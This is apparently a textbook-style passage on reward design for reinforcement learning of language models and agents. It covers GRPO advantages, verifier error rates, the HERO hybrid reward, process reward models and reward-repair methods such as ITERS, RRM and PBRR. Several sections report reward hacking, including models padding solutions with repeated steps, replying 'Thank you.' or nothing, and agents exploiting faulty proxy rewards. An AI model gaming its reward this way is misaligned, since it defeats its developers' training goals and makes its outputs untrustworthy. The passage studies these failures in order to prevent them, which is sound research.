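Developers who train a language model to solve mathematics problems or write programs can often check its work automatically. A verifier gives an environment reward r of 1 if the final answer matches the reference or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This reward arrives only at the end of an answer that can be thousands of tokens long, and it is the same for a near miss as for nonsense, which a learned reward model can distinguish. Adding the model's scores to the verifier's reward is a form of augmentation, so the weight λ matters as before, but the usual training algorithm for language models can change its effect.

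### Groups in which every answer gets the same mark

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO without a critic. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. psrl's *GRPO*, a documentation page for a software library, gives the advantage of answer i as

Adv_i = (r_i − mean) / (sd + ε)

The mean and standard deviation (sd) are those of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

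Suppose one of four answers passes, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The passing answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failing answer has an advantage of about −0.58. The algorithm makes every token of the passing answer more likely and every token of the failing answers less likely.

If all four answers fail or all four pass, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the gradient, apart from any penalty for moving away from the reference policy, even though generating and checking the answers used compute.

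Groups in which every answer gets the same mark are common on problems that are very hard or very easy for the model. If each of eight independent answers passes with probability 0.5, all eight get the same mark less than 1% of the time. This rises to 66% at a probability of 0.05 or 0.95, and to 92% at 0.01. A reward model can still distinguish the answers in these groups because it rarely gives two answers exactly the same score.

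### How often verifiers and reward models are wrong

A verifier that rejects correct answers creates still more of these groups. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measured this error using 250 mathematics problems that are hard to solve or whose answers are hard to check. Three language models each answered every problem, and the paper compared several checkers on the resulting 750 answers.

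| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| math_reward, in the training library verl | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| math_verify, in verl | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify, a separate library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| A language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The first three apply fixed rules. They fail when answers differ in form, such as when solutions are listed in another order or several answers are boxed instead of one. AceMath-7B-RM is a mathematics reward model, used here to accept any answer that scores at or above a threshold. At a threshold of 1, it accepts most of the correct answers but also nearly half of the wrong ones. At 7, it accepts fewer correct answers and far more wrong ones than verl's math_verify, so it is a poor substitute for the verifier.

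The reward model is better at ranking answers. Tao and colleagues took groups containing both passing and failing answers from one training step and calculated the probability that a passing answer scored higher than a failing one. The median across groups was 0.92 and the mean was 0.79. In 13.7% of groups, the probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, which is close to chance.

### HERO: ranking answers without overruling the verifier

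Tao and colleagues use the reward model only for ranking. Their method, HERO, splits each group into passing and failing answers and rescales the scores separately in each part. Let u be an answer's position between the lowest score in its part (u = 0) and the highest (u = 1). The reward is then

- −α + 2αu for an answer that fails
- 1 − β + 2βu for an answer that passes

Failing answers therefore earn between −α and α, and passing answers earn between 1 − β and 1 + β. The next table applies this to a made-up group, with α = β = 0.05, and compares the results with a plain average of the verifier's mark and the raw score.

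| Verifier | Score m | Plain average | GRPO advantage | HERO reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 5 | 3.0 | 0.73 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Pass | 2 | 1.5 | −0.52 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Fail | 7 | 3.5 | 1.15 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Fail | 1 | 0.5 | −1.36 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

With the plain average, the update raises the probability of a wrong answer the most and lowers that of one of the correct answers. HERO ranks both passing answers above both failing ones and uses the reward model's scores only to separate answers with the same pass or fail result.

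Passing answers always rank above failing ones only if α + β < 1, because a failing answer can earn as much as α and a passing answer as little as 1 − β. Tao and colleagues allow any values up to 1, and with α = β = 0.6 a failing answer could earn 0.6 while a passing one earned 0.4. Their experiments used values between 0.05 and 0.2, which satisfy this condition. Even then, a correct answer that the verifier rejects can rank first among the failing answers but still ranks below every answer that passed.

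HERO also gives each prompt a weight that depends on how much the reward model's scores vary within the group:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) × σ(k(s − s̄))

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores for this prompt, s̄ is a running average of s across prompts, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. With w_min = 0.5, w_max = 2 and k = 5, a prompt with average variation has a weight of 1.25. The weight rises to about 1.89 if s is 0.5 above the average and falls to about 0.61 if s is 0.5 below. The weighting is meant to give prompts whose answers differ in quality more influence on the update. The program multiplies all rewards for a prompt by the same w, so their order does not change.

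### What HERO gained

For the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, then trained it by GRPO on 2,000 problems with eight answers per prompt. One version of the training set contained only problems whose answers the verifier could check, a second contained only problems where it had failed on sample solutions, and a third mixed the two kinds.

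Four of the tests had answers that are easy to verify. For the other two, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with the reference. Each cell in the table gives the average score on the easy-to-verify tests, then the average on the hard-to-verify tests. The fine-tuned model scored 48.2 and 47.1 before reinforcement learning.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
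| Easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best in every comparison, and its lead was largest where the verifier was reliable. When the training problems were hard to verify, most answers failed the check, and training with the verifier alone made the model slightly worse on the easy tests. HERO avoided that decline, but it beat the reward model alone by less than three points on both sets of tests.

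Better checking accounts for part of HERO's gain on the hard tests. When Tao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model, as the verifier, training on the easy-to-verify problems gave an average of 62.5 on the hard tests, compared with 57.1 for the rule-based verifier and 66.3 for HERO. Changing the verifier therefore gave more than half of HERO's improvement over the rule-based verifier, without any continuous scores.

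A plain weighted sum of the two rewards did not produce this gain. The researchers tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the verifier's reward. Training with the best of the three sums gave scores of 58.7 on the easy tests and 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, one of the hard tests. Training with the verifier alone gave 58.3 and 61.0, and HERO gave 62.0 and 73.2.

The scale of the scores may explain part of the failure. If AceMath's scores are added unscaled, two answers can differ by several points, while the verifier's mark adds at most one. In runs trained with the reward model alone on hard-to-verify problems, the average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test collapsed. A fixed weight for the verifier that looks sensible at the start of training can therefore be far too small later. HERO's rescaling removes this drift by fixing the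 range of the scores in every group.

A much larger reward model made no clear difference. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter AceMath model with the 72-billion-parameter version raised the easy average from 62.0 to 62.8 and lowered HardVerify-Math from 73.2 to 71.4. That drop is too small to interpret, because HardVerify-Math has 250 problems and the model answered each once, so a score near 73% has a standard error of almost three points. HERO's 12-point lead over the verifier on the same test is harder to attribute to chance.

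Other comparisons in the paper need the same caution. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, plots accuracy on one of the easy tests during training. HERO's curve starts at 72.8% and the verifier's at 69.2%, although both runs start from the same fine-tuned model. HERO passes 80% by step 30, while the verifier's run reaches that level only around step 300.

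With a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO again had the best average on both sets of tests after training on easy-to-verify problems. But on HardVerify-Math alone, it scored 28.4, below the verifier's 31.6 and the reward model's 29.6.

### Dividing by the standard deviation cancels α

In a group where every answer fails, HERO's rewards lie between −α and α. A small α gives the reward model little influence there only if the algorithm does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

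Suppose four failing answers have scores of 1, 3, 5 and 7. With α = 0.05, their rewards are −0.05, −0.017, 0.017 and 0.05. The mean is zero and the standard deviation is about 0.037, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If α were 0.005, the rewards and standard deviation would both be ten times smaller, so the advantages would be the same. The reward model therefore determines the whole gradient for this group unless α is small enough for the constant ε to matter. ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage module*, which documents another library's GRPO, gives a default ε of one millionth. The highest-scoring failure has a larger advantage (1.34) than the best passing answer in the earlier group (1.09).

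Without the division, the advantages would be the rewards minus their mean. They would range from −0.05 to 0.05, while the best passing answer in the earlier group would have an advantage of 0.55. The parameter α would limit the reward model's influence as intended.

Tao and colleagues do not say whether HERO used the division. They trained with verl, and according to its documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, developers should switch the division off to get a variant called Dr. GRPO. The settings listed in the HERO paper do not include this change, so HERO probably did divide.

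However, Tao and colleagues report that the prompt weights raised the easy average from 60.8 to 62.0 and HardVerify-Math from 69.4 to 73.2. The weights should have no effect if the program divides by the standard deviation, because multiplying every reward in a group by w also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by w, and the division cancels it. The division may have been off. The program may instead have applied w after computing the advantages, since the paper calls this step "advantage reweighting" although its formula multiplies the reward. Chance variation between runs could also produce differences of this size.

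The answer affects how to read the experiments on α. On easy-to-verify training problems, α = 0.05 gave the best results, and raising it to 0.2 lowered the easy average from 62.0 to 59.4. On mixed problems, 0.1 was best. Tao and colleagues suggest that a wider range helps when many groups contain only passing or only failing answers, because it adds variation within them. If the division is switched on, that explanation can't be right, because the advantages in those groups don't depend on α. It would matter only in groups with both passing and failing answers.

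*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* supports dividing by the standard deviation because it acts as an adaptive step size, which improves convergence when prompts differ in how sharply the gradient changes. The paper reports more stable training with the division on synthetic tasks and school mathematics problems. When answers are marked 0 or 1, the standard deviation is largest when half of them pass, so it measures how much the answers to a prompt disagree, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* points out. When the differences between answers come from a reward model, the standard deviation instead measures the spread of the model's scores, and a disagreement over style counts as much as one over correctness.

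When every answer in a group fails, whether the group should produce a large update depends on why the answers failed. If some are correct but the verifier rejected them for their format, the reward model can recover a useful signal. If all of them are wrong, the update makes the most convincing one more likely, which helps only if that answer is also closer to a correct solution. The ranking figures above come from groups with both passing and failing answers, so they are not direct evidence about groups where every answer fails.

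The results suggest that the reward model's scores for failing answers are useful overall. Using the reward model only among failing answers gave 61.4 on the easy tests and 68.4 on HardVerify-Math. Using it only among passing answers gave 60.3 and 65.2, and not using it gave 59.4 and 62.2.

### Why the sum of step scores is a bad reward

HERO scores whole answers, so every token in an answer shares the same advantage, including those in a correct step that came before the mistake. A process reward model scores each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the reward for step t as

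r_t = log q(step t is correct, given the problem and the steps so far)

where q is the model's estimated probability. The textbook cites work by Lightman and colleagues that found step-by-step supervision highly effective for mathematical reasoning. It also warns that a model may reward steps that look plausible instead of steps that are valid.

A more basic problem arises when the agent maximises the sum of the step scores plus a final reward of 1 for a correct answer. Suppose every step has q = 0.9 and the program uses q itself as the reward for each step. A five-step solution then receives 4.5 for its steps. Adding five steps that restate earlier ones raises this to 9, and the extra 4.5 is more than the reward for a correct answer. The agent in the four-state example shuttled between A and B for the same reason.

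If the program rewards each step with log q, each step lowers the total by about 0.105. Five steps lower it by 0.53 and one step by 0.11, so the agent gets a higher total by skipping steps. Summing step scores encourages padding when a typical score is positive and stopping early when it is negative, so a developer can reverse the incentive by adding a constant to every score.

Researchers have seen both learned reward models and final-answer checks reward poor responses. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes models that obtained very high returns by repeating unnecessary steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports one model that learned to put its whole solution into a single step with an enormous number of tokens, which left the process reward model with nothing to compare, and another that learned to reply "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing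 at all. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also describes correct final answers reached by incorrect reasoning, which a final-answer check cannot detect.

The one-step solutions came from the choice of baseline. To compute advantages, the program subtracted the average step reward of the other answers from every step. If that average is 0.1 and two answers each have a total reward of 0.6, the subtraction reduces the total to 0.4 for an answer with two steps and to 0 for an answer with six. *Stop Summation* avoids this with a baseline defined per token.

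### Four ways to pay for steps

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* proposes two remedies. Clipping caps each step's score at η and then subtracts η, so most steps receive a reward of 0 and only those scoring below η receive a negative one. The Delta mechanism uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward and gives the last step no process reward. *Stop Summation* instead evaluates a solution by its lowest-scoring step.

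The table compares them for a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. The filler steps come after the first step and each score 0.9, and the clipping limit is 0.8. The numbers exclude the reward for the final answer.

| Process reward | Three steps | With three filler steps | One long step scoring 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.4 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Clipped sum | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Delta, total | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
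| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

All three remedies remove the gain from padding. Clipping and the minimum still favour one long step, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. The final-answer reward has to outweigh this preference, which it can do only if the model needs the intermediate steps to get the answer right.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite direction, rewarding each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The later scores cancel, so the return from step k is that step's weighted score plus the reward for a correct final answer. An error in a step's score can therefore still change which step the model prefers. For example, a filler step that scores 0.9 gets credit for that score. One of the paper's variants clips the scores first, which reduces this credit to zero.

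Progress rewards are closer to shaping. Each step's reward is the change it makes in the estimated chance of reaching a correct answer. If the estimate starts at 0.3, stays there after a restatement of the problem and rises to 0.6 after a useful step, the restatement gets a reward of 0 and the useful step gets 0.3. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method called PUM that trains a model on this kind of gain from a partial solution.

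The rule about terminal states from potential-based shaping applies here too. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.9 just before a wrong final answer. If the program stops adding shaping rewards at that point, the model keeps a reward of 0.6 for a persuasive mistake. If the program instead sets the final potential to zero, the last step loses 0.9 and the shaping rewards total −0.3, as they do for every solution to this problem, right or wrong.

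A developer can also withhold process rewards unless the final answer passes. The same survey describes Posterior-GRPO, which does this for code by rewarding the reasoning only if the program runs successfully, so the model gains nothing from plausible steps that lead to a failing program. But if every answer in a group fails, the gradient is again zero, and in HERO the scores for failing answers contributed more than the scores for passing ones.

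None of these formulas corrects an inaccurate process reward model. *Stop Summation* shows a run on Qwen2.5-7B that combined process rewards with a verifier. With the process rewards doubled, training collapsed at step 365, and both reward and accuracy fell sharply.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the evidence since

When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, it used rule-based checks of answers and format to reward reasoning instead of a learned reward model. Its researchers avoided neural reward models for scoring answers or steps mainly because such models may be open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes extra computing and complicates the process. They also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They did use reward models for general requests,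 where no rule could check the answer.

HERO shows that a reward model can help at a small scale if the verifier's result takes precedence. This does not refute DeepSeek's concern about what happens to a reward model under much longer optimisation, because HERO used training sets of 2,000 problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much accurate step rewards could help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The problem asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. Before training, the model solved it in 3.9% of attempts. At that rate, about 73% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one.

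| Reward | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 10.2% |
| Partial credit for steps | 92.2% |

To assign partial credit, a 32-billion-parameter language model checked each solution for five milestones. These were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and a correct final answer was worth 1. Clay and colleagues gave later milestones more credit because equal rewards could lead the model being trained to reach only the first few. They deducted 0.3 for circular reasoning without a correct answer and 0.5 for a missing final answer. Each milestone counted only once.

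This is close to a best case for process rewards, because the researchers knew the solution, wrote the milestones for this one problem, and tested the model on the same problem it had trained on. A general-purpose process reward model has to judge steps in solutions nobody has written down. Clay and colleagues note that such models have had mixed results in earlier work.

Partial credit also failed when the model started with too little ability to solve the problem. In one condition, the researchers first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, which reduced its success rate to zero. With step rewards, its average reward then rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem. The reward scheme gave exactly 0.6 for the answer 118, a near miss that results from counting one pair twice, so the model may have settled on that answer.

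Clay and colleagues found similar results on a simpler task, in which models were rewarded for producing a particular film quotation. The reward was either given only for an exact match or graded by the number of edits needed to reach the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B, which produced the quotation 0.5% of the time before training, reached 10.0% with the exact-match reward and 48.8% with the graded one. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples before training, and neither reward changed that.

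## Repairing a wrong reward function with human feedback

The methods so far add to an environment reward that is sparse or incomplete. When the reward encourages unwanted behaviour, the designer has to change it. Designers usually train an agent, watch what it does, edit the reward by hand and train again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect this process is slow and depends on expertise that many designers lack. Reward correction automates the edit by learning the reward's error from human feedback.

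### The residual formulation

As before, the true reward r* is the sum of a proxy reward r, supplied by the designer, and a correction g, learned from human feedback. This correction, or residual, is the part of the true reward that r leaves out or gets wrong.

Suppose the designer in the four-state example wrongly gives a reward of 0.2 for every step that ends in the decoy D. An agent that goes to D and stays there earns a discounted return of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, compared with 0.9 for the direct route A–B–G. The agent that stays in D never reaches the goal, so its true return is 0.

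| Correction g | Return of A–B–G | Return of staying in D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 2 |
| −0.2 at D (exact) | 0.9 | 0 |
| −0.15 at D | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| −0.15 at D and −0.5 at G | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The exact correction is −0.2 for steps that end in D and zero elsewhere, but −0.15 is enough, because any correction below about −0.12 makes the direct route best from A and leaving best from D. The feedback therefore has to show where the error is and what sign it has, but not its precise size.

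The last row shows that an error in the correction can cancel its benefit. If g also wrongly subtracts 0.5 from the goal reward, A–B–G earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and staying in D is best again.

### When a correction needs less feedback

In this example, only two of the six transitions need correcting (A to D and D to D), while a reward learned from scratch has to get all six roughly right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue more generally that learning g may take less data when the correction is simpler than the full reward. The learner can also start by assuming g is zero and change it only where the feedback requires, whereas a reward learned from scratch has no such default.

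A useful proxy also improves the feedback. An agent with a randomly initialised reward model behaves almost at random at first, so people must compare runs that are all bad. If the agent is instead trained on a reasonable proxy, it attempts the task from the start, and its runs are easier to judge.

These advantages depend on the proxy containing some information about the task. If it contains none, the correction is at least as complicated as the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by giving their repair method a randomly initialised neural network as the proxy. The method did not recover near-optimal performance in a small grid world, and they recommend learning from scratch in such cases.

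### Treating the given reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell et al. (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the reward the designer wrote and ask what it reveals about the reward the designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward:

P(r* | r) ∝ P(r | r*) × P(r*)

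The term P(r | r*) is high when an agent trained on r does well under r* in the training environment. P(r*) is the designer's or researcher's prior belief about the true reward.

Suppose the designer tested the four-state reward in a version of the task that had no D. True rewards of 0.2, 0 and −1 at D would all fit the designer's choice equally well, because the agent never went there. *Inverse Reward Design* uses this uncertainty to plan cautiously, avoiding states where the plausible rewards differ. When D appears in a later version of the task, the agent takes the direct route without any new feedback.

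The method is less useful if D was already in the training environment. An agent trained on the faulty proxy would have stayed in D, and because the method assumes that the designer approved of this, the mistaken 0.2 would count as evidence that staying in D is good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that inverse reward design requires a proxy that already produces near-optimal behaviour, and their own test environments do not have one.

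*Active Inverse Reward Design*, a 2018 follow-up, adds questions for the designer. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues describe these in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) as repeated choices between two reward functions. They object that the method requires a list of everything the reward might depend on and a user who understands how each item affects the agent.

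### Learning a penalty from marked behaviour

Gajcin and colleagues instead ask people to judge behaviour. They call their method ITERS, for iterative reward shaping, but it is a form of correction because they intend the feedback to override the environment reward.

After the agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, the program shows the user the ten runs that score highest under the current reward. If the agent has found a way to exploit the reward, these runs are likely to show it. The user marks the start and end of any stretch of unwanted behavior. They can also explain the objection by naming a feature of the state or the actions, or by writing a rule such as "more than five orders in a week".

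The explanation lets the program get more out of each mark. It generates 10,000 variants of the marked stretch, keeping whatever the explanation mentions and randomising the rest. A neural network learns from these variants to predict how many times the user has marked a given stretch. The agent then trains on

r − λ × (predicted number of marks)

and the cycle repeats. (The paper's formula has a plus sign, but its text describes the term as a penalty.)

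The penalty grows each time the user marks the same behaviour. In the four-state example with λ = 0.1, one mark would reduce the reward for each step in D from 0.2 to 0.1. Staying there would still earn 1, more than the 0.9 for going to the goal. A second mark would reduce the reward in D to zero, and the agent would go to the goal.

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks, each with a reward that left out one cost.

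| Task | Missing cost | Behaviour the user marked | Best λ | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | Turning | Four turns in a row | 0.1 | 3 |
| Highway driving | Changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 2 | 123.33 |
| Inventory management | Deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 0.5 | 4.34 |

In the grid, the agent lost 1 for each step forward and nothing for turning, so it learned to turn on the spot. In the grid and inventory tasks, ITERS with the best λ matched an agent trained on the true reward. On the highway, it matched that agent's number of lane changes. The highway task needed many more marks because its states are continuous and the agent can weave between lanes in many ways.

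In the grid, λ values of 0.01 and 0.05 were too weak for the agent to match the expert agent within 50 rounds, and the agent learned more slowly with 0.2 than with 0.1. Gajcin and colleagues suspect that a large penalty also discourages good actions.

These tests favoured the method because a program stood in for the user and marked exactly the behaviour that the missing cost would have discouraged. They used three runs per setting and did not compare the method with another repair method. The penalty also depends on several past steps. In the grid, the agent sees its position and direction but not its recent turns, so it can't always tell whether one more turn will trigger the penalty.

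### Residual Reward Models and their robot results

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, learn the correction from preferences between short segments of behaviour. Their method, RRM, trains on

r(s, a) + g(s, a, r(s, a))

The network for g receives the proxy's value as an extra input and outputs values between −1 and 1. This limit replaces a squared penalty on g, which follows from assuming that the true reward is normally distributed around the proxy. Because the limit also restricts how much g can correct, the program scales down proxies that vary too widely. For example, if a proxy gave 5 for each step in D, g could lower this only to 4.

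For the proxy, Cao and colleagues tried hand-written distances, rewards learned from demonstrations, and code written by the language model GPT-5. For a simulated two-legged walking robot, GPT-5 wrote a reward worth up to 1 for speed, 0.5 for an upright body and 0.5 for standing at the right height. A robot that stood still could therefore collect about half the maximum. The learned term had to cancel some of this reward before it could help, and the robot learned more slowly than with a simpler proxy that rewarded only an upright body.

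A designer could instead fine-tune an existing reward network on preferences. On a button-pressing task, fine-tuning stalled at a 20% success rate, while RRM reached 100% with the same initial reward. Fine-tuning stalled because the network's gradients fell almost to zero when training switched from demonstrations to preferences. RRM leaves the original network unchanged and trains only g.

Across six simulated tasks with direct access to the state and two that used camera images, RRM learned faster than PEBBLE, an established method that learns the whole reward from preferences. It was also more robust to errors in the preference labels. On a button-pressing task with 10% of the labels flipped, RRM with a hand-written proxy reward succeeded in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 16.0% for a method without a proxy. With 15% flipped, the success rates were 46.0% and 2.3%.

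The team then transferred policies from simulation to a real Franka Panda robot arm.

| Task | Training steps in simulation | PEBBLE success | RRM success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Reach | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Push | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 600,000 | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Pick-and-Reach | 800,000 | 0.0% | 95.0% |

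The clearest gain was on Pick-and-Reach, where the proxy reward was the negative distance between the hand and the object. The final differences on the other two tasks are small enough to be due to chance. Cao and colleagues describe each figure as an average over 100 episodes, but 100 episodes can't produce the reported success rate of 33.3%. All the published rates would be consistent with 60 episodes.

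The robot experiments tested whether the finished policies work outside simulation. They didn't test human feedback, because the preferences came from the simulator's true reward. A separate simulated experiment used 400 comparisons from five volunteers, and RRM again learned faster than PEBBLE. However, the volunteers could see each segment's total reward on the screen, which wouldn't be possible in a task whose true reward is unknown.

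RRM can recover from a proxy with the wrong sign. On the button task, it reached 100% success with a negated proxy because the network learned that low proxy values went with preferred behaviour. But on a door-unlocking task, the negated proxy made RRM slower than PEBBLE, so a misleading proxy can require more feedback than no proxy.

### The repair loop and its reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first posted Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) in October 2025. It uses the same sum, r + g, but is designed for proxies that lead to very bad behaviour. An agent trained on such a proxy may produce only bad runs, and comparing these runs with one another reveals little about good behaviour.

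PBRR therefore compares the agent with a reference policy. This could be a policy already in use, a set of hand-written rules or an imitation of a few human demonstrations. It doesn't have to perform well. The loop has four steps:

1. Train a policy on r + g, with g equal to zero in the first round.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better in each pair made up of one run from each policy.
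4. Fit a new g to all the preferences collected so far, then return to step 1.

A one-step task shows why this can be efficient. The agent chooses one of four options, and the reference policy always chooses R.

| Option | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 1 |
| X | 7 | 5 |
| Y | 6 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 3 |

The first agent chooses W, and a person prefers R. If the program then lowers W's value below 3, the next agent chooses X, which is the best option. One comparison has repaired the reward, even though the values for X and Y are still too high. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that such a task exists for any number of options n. A method that compares options at random would need n/2 comparisons on average to include the option with the misleading reward, or 50 for 100 options.

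The program could also satisfy the person's preference by raising R above 9. The agent would then choose R, and every later comparison would be between R and itself, so the agent would never discover X.

### Three terms in the loss

PBRR uses a loss that favours the first response. It divides the preferences into those the original proxy predicts correctly ("agree") and those it gets wrong ("disagree"). Let g(τ) be the discounted total correction along a run τ. The program minimises

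L(g) = L_pref(r + g) + λ₁ × average over agree of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ × average over disagree of g(preferred run)²

The first term is the usual preference loss, applied to the corrected reward.

The second term discourages any correction to runs that the proxy already ranks correctly. Doing so assumes that a correct ranking means the underlying rewards are right, which is not always true. In the one-step task, the proxy correctly ranks X above R but overstates the value of X by 2.

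The third term applies when the proxy ranks a pair wrongly. It penalises changes to the reward of the preferred run but not the rejected one, so lowering the rejected run's reward fixes the ranking with the smallest penalty. In the four-state example, suppose each run lasts at most 20 steps. The faulty proxy gives about 1.76 for staying in D and 0.9 for A–B–G, but the person prefers A–B–G. Lowering the reward at D by 0.15 changes the difference between the runs as much as raising the goal reward by about 1.46, so both give the same preference loss. The third term adds about 1.7λ₂ for raising the goal reward and nothing for lowering the reward at D.

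This design takes advantage of proxies that are over-optimistic, meaning they never give less than the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking involve this kind of error. For example, a racing agent that circles through checkpoints collects points its designer never meant it to accumulate. Lowering the reward for exploited behaviour leaves the agent free to try other behaviour that still appears rewarding. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the program collects more pairs that the proxy ranks correctly, and these smaller weights allow other corrections if the proxy isn't optimistic.

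### Tests on four faulty rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks from earlier work on reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | What the agent does | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits their political cost | Keeps strict rules when infections are low | Imitates real governments' strategies |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Prioritises financial cost | Sacrifices the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
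| Motorway traffic | Rewards mean speed | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a simulated driver |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Rewards a sprinkler that only makes tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

The researchers knew the true reward in each task and used it to simulate the preferences instead of collecting them from people. They sampled the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so some were wrong, mainly when the two runs were of similar quality.

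The baselines included a method that learned the whole reward from preferences, RRM, and versions of both that discouraged the agent from leaving the reference policy. Another baseline trained on the uncorrected proxy with a similar restriction. To compare tasks, the researchers rescaled each policy's true return J:

score = (J − J_reference) / (J_true − J_reference)

A score of 0 matches the reference policy and a score of 1 matches an agent trained on the true reward. The graphs cut off scores below −1.

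After two updates, PBRR scored substantially higher than every baseline on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, traffic, it matched the method that learned from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline on all four tasks, and it always outperformed the reference policy. Its scores were also steadier on three tasks, while some other methods got worse with more preferences.

These results used three random seeds. The researchers later added six more seeds for the five methods that learn from preferences, although most of these runs covered fewer rounds. With nine seeds, PBRR was significantly better than every baseline in at least one round on every task except traffic. This is a lenient standard because it gives PBRR several chances to win. Once feedback had begun, no baseline was ever significantly better than PBRR.

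The tomato task helps explain why the other methods struggled. People preferred runs with more tomatoes, so the method that learned from scratch rewarded every visit to a tomato. The true reward counts only the first visit, and the agent ended up staying at a single tomato. RRM compared runs that all headed for the sprinkler. The better runs passed more tomatoes on the way, so RRM raised the reward along that route, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid.

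PBRR still needed many labels. Each round used 361 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. The pandemic comparisons involved only 158 separate runs, so a person might save effort by ranking the runs instead of judging every pair, though each run is a record of 192 policy decisions.

The researchers also chose settings such as network size and learning rate using runs from an agent trained on the true reward. A real project would lack such an agent, since a designer who had one would not need to repair the reward. The researchers tuned both rewards learned from scratch and corrections this way, so the advantage probably doesn't explain PBRR's lead.

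### Which parts of the method matter

Replacing PBRR's loss with the ordinary preference loss made training less stable and lowered the true return on all four tasks. In the tomato task, the ordinary loss raised the reward of the places the reference policy visited, so the agent copied that policy and missed the other tomatoes. With PBRR's loss, the RRM baselines matched PBRR's efficiency only in traffic. Both the loss and the comparisons with a reference policy therefore contribute to PBRR's performance.

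The importance of the extra terms in the loss depended on the task. Removing the second term hurt performance most in the pandemic task, and removing the third hurt most in the insulin task. Removing either one made no difference in the other two tasks.

Performance changed little when the researchers replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialised one. They conclude that the reference matters because it visits different states and takes different actions from the faulty agent. Replacing half of these comparisons with comparisons between two runs of the current agent made early learning worse in the tomato and pandemic tasks, although it eventually improved the pandemic result.

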